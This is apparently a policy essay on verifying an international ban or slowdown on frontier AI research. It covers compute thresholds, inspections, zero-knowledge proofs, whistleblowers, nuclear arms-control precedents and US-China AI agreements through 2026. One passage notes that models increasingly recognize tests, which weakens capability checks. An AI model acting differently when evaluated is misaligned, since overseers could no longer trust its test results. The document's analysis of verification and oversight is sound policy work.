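*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study that found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight H100s need about 11 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no way to find every computer of that size in the world. Eight is also below the draft agreement's limit of 16, so researchers could do much of the forbidden work on chips that nobody has to declare. They would still need larger experiments to confirm many of their results, because ideas that work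 at a small scale often fail at a larger one.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Eight target secret projects, twelve target known AI companies and other organizations that could do such research, five target the use of declared chips, and three aim to keep capable models and methods from spreading. For secret projects, Scher expects the most from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, software could scan their code and alert human inspectors only when it finds something suspicious.

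Another measure takes advantage of the fact that a secret discovery is worth little without a large data center to use it in. Inspectors at declared sites would check the code of each training run for methods that nobody has published. A violator who found a better method on eight hidden chips could then not use it on the largest machines without exposing the research. (A violator who also had a large hidden data center could avoid the check.)

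Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted computation and known methods don't explain. Air measurements revealed secret CFC-11 production in a similar way, but that evidence was much stronger because scientists could calculate fairly well how fast CFC-11 should decline. Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be, and models are increasingly able to recognize tests. Scher would treat an unexplained improvement only as a reason to investigate.

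So far, advancing the most capable models has taken skills that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors obey the law. Their compliance would matter less if AI systems did the research, since a violator would then need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do such research, but leading companies already use AI for part of their research.

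AI research produces code and logs, so it may be somewhat easier to check than the biological research that the 1972 convention left out. But Scher is still unsure whether countries could verify a ban.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese, American and European authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the problem that governments must turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, "no dangerous AI" is too vague to check, but inspectors could test the claim that a certain group of chips ran only finished models in October.

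The paper discusses three approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary. The methods in earlier sections fit these headings fairly well. Auditors and interviews are oversight, zero-knowledge tests are proofs, and secure chips and network taps are infrastructure. Combining them makes sense because their weaknesses differ. For example, auditors may learn secrets, and a proof covers only the model a developer presents.

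Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The joint nuclear experiment of 1988 is an encouraging precedent, but they describe no system that is ready to adopt. Some methods are more developed than others, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

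*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments don't have to wait for better technology to check limits on AI. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies in each other's countries and could read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own.

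This would probably work well at the inspected companies, but it would give up nearly all secrecy. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal most of these secrets anyway, and point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. But those inspectors saw covered warheads and learned almost nothing about the designs, while whole-lab inspectors would see the equivalent of the blueprints. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' sales with declared chips. They think this could be straightforward, but the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips suggests otherwise.

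### Can preparation make verification manageable?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argued that, with preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could become no harder than those that states had managed with nuclear weapons. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without revealing secrets. Governments would have to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers they could quickly extend once they wanted a stronger agreement.

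Baker's evidence is the record of nuclear verification. The strongest verification system for each type of treaty had no known major failure, and each developed from a weaker system. This is encouraging, but the record includes only a few known attempts at serious violations, and it would not include any that went undiscovered.

Neither preparation is complete. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that significant progress was still needed on the technical problems, and no international body has even a limited system for inspecting AI chips.

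Baker's conclusion also applies only to training on thousands of specialized chips. At the rate of improvement assumed in the draft agreement, a model that takes 3,000 chips to train today would take about 110 in three years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that its plans would be much less compelling if training methods improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Both have happened to some extent since it was published in 2024.

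Other critics think a lead in AI is too valuable for a state to give up. Coe and Vaynman's model gives a rough estimate of when this would make verification fail. With the numbers used earlier, raising the violator's prize from 5 to 8 raises the share of unfinished attempts that the other side must detect from 42 to 75 percent. If the prize is above about 10, even certain detection is not enough. The required share falls if the two countries gain more from the deal. If they came to fear the technology itself, and the deal was worth twice as much to them, detecting 32 percent would be enough for a prize of 8.

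Baker could therefore be right about large training runs in the next few years, and the critics about a limit meant to last for decades. Daley's argument that better monitoring can also reveal more secrets applies to both. Preparing early is more valuable because computing needs are falling, so a monitoring system that governments start building in five years may have to find much smaller sites. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

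### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new dialogue as a formal outcome, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. The channel resembles the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which also didn't limit any weapons. They agreed on the hotline in June 1963, about a month before they settled the test ban.

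Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

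None of these agreements is a verified limit. The dialogue and the channel restrict nothing, and the military understanding has no announced monitoring. The understanding would also be extremely hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person to approve each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't. Its owner may be able to switch between the two with a software update.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out an international inspectorate, though perhaps not a treaty in which the two countries inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more modest goal for the talks, which is to share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. The two countries could do that without inspectors,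 because neither would be promising to give anything up.
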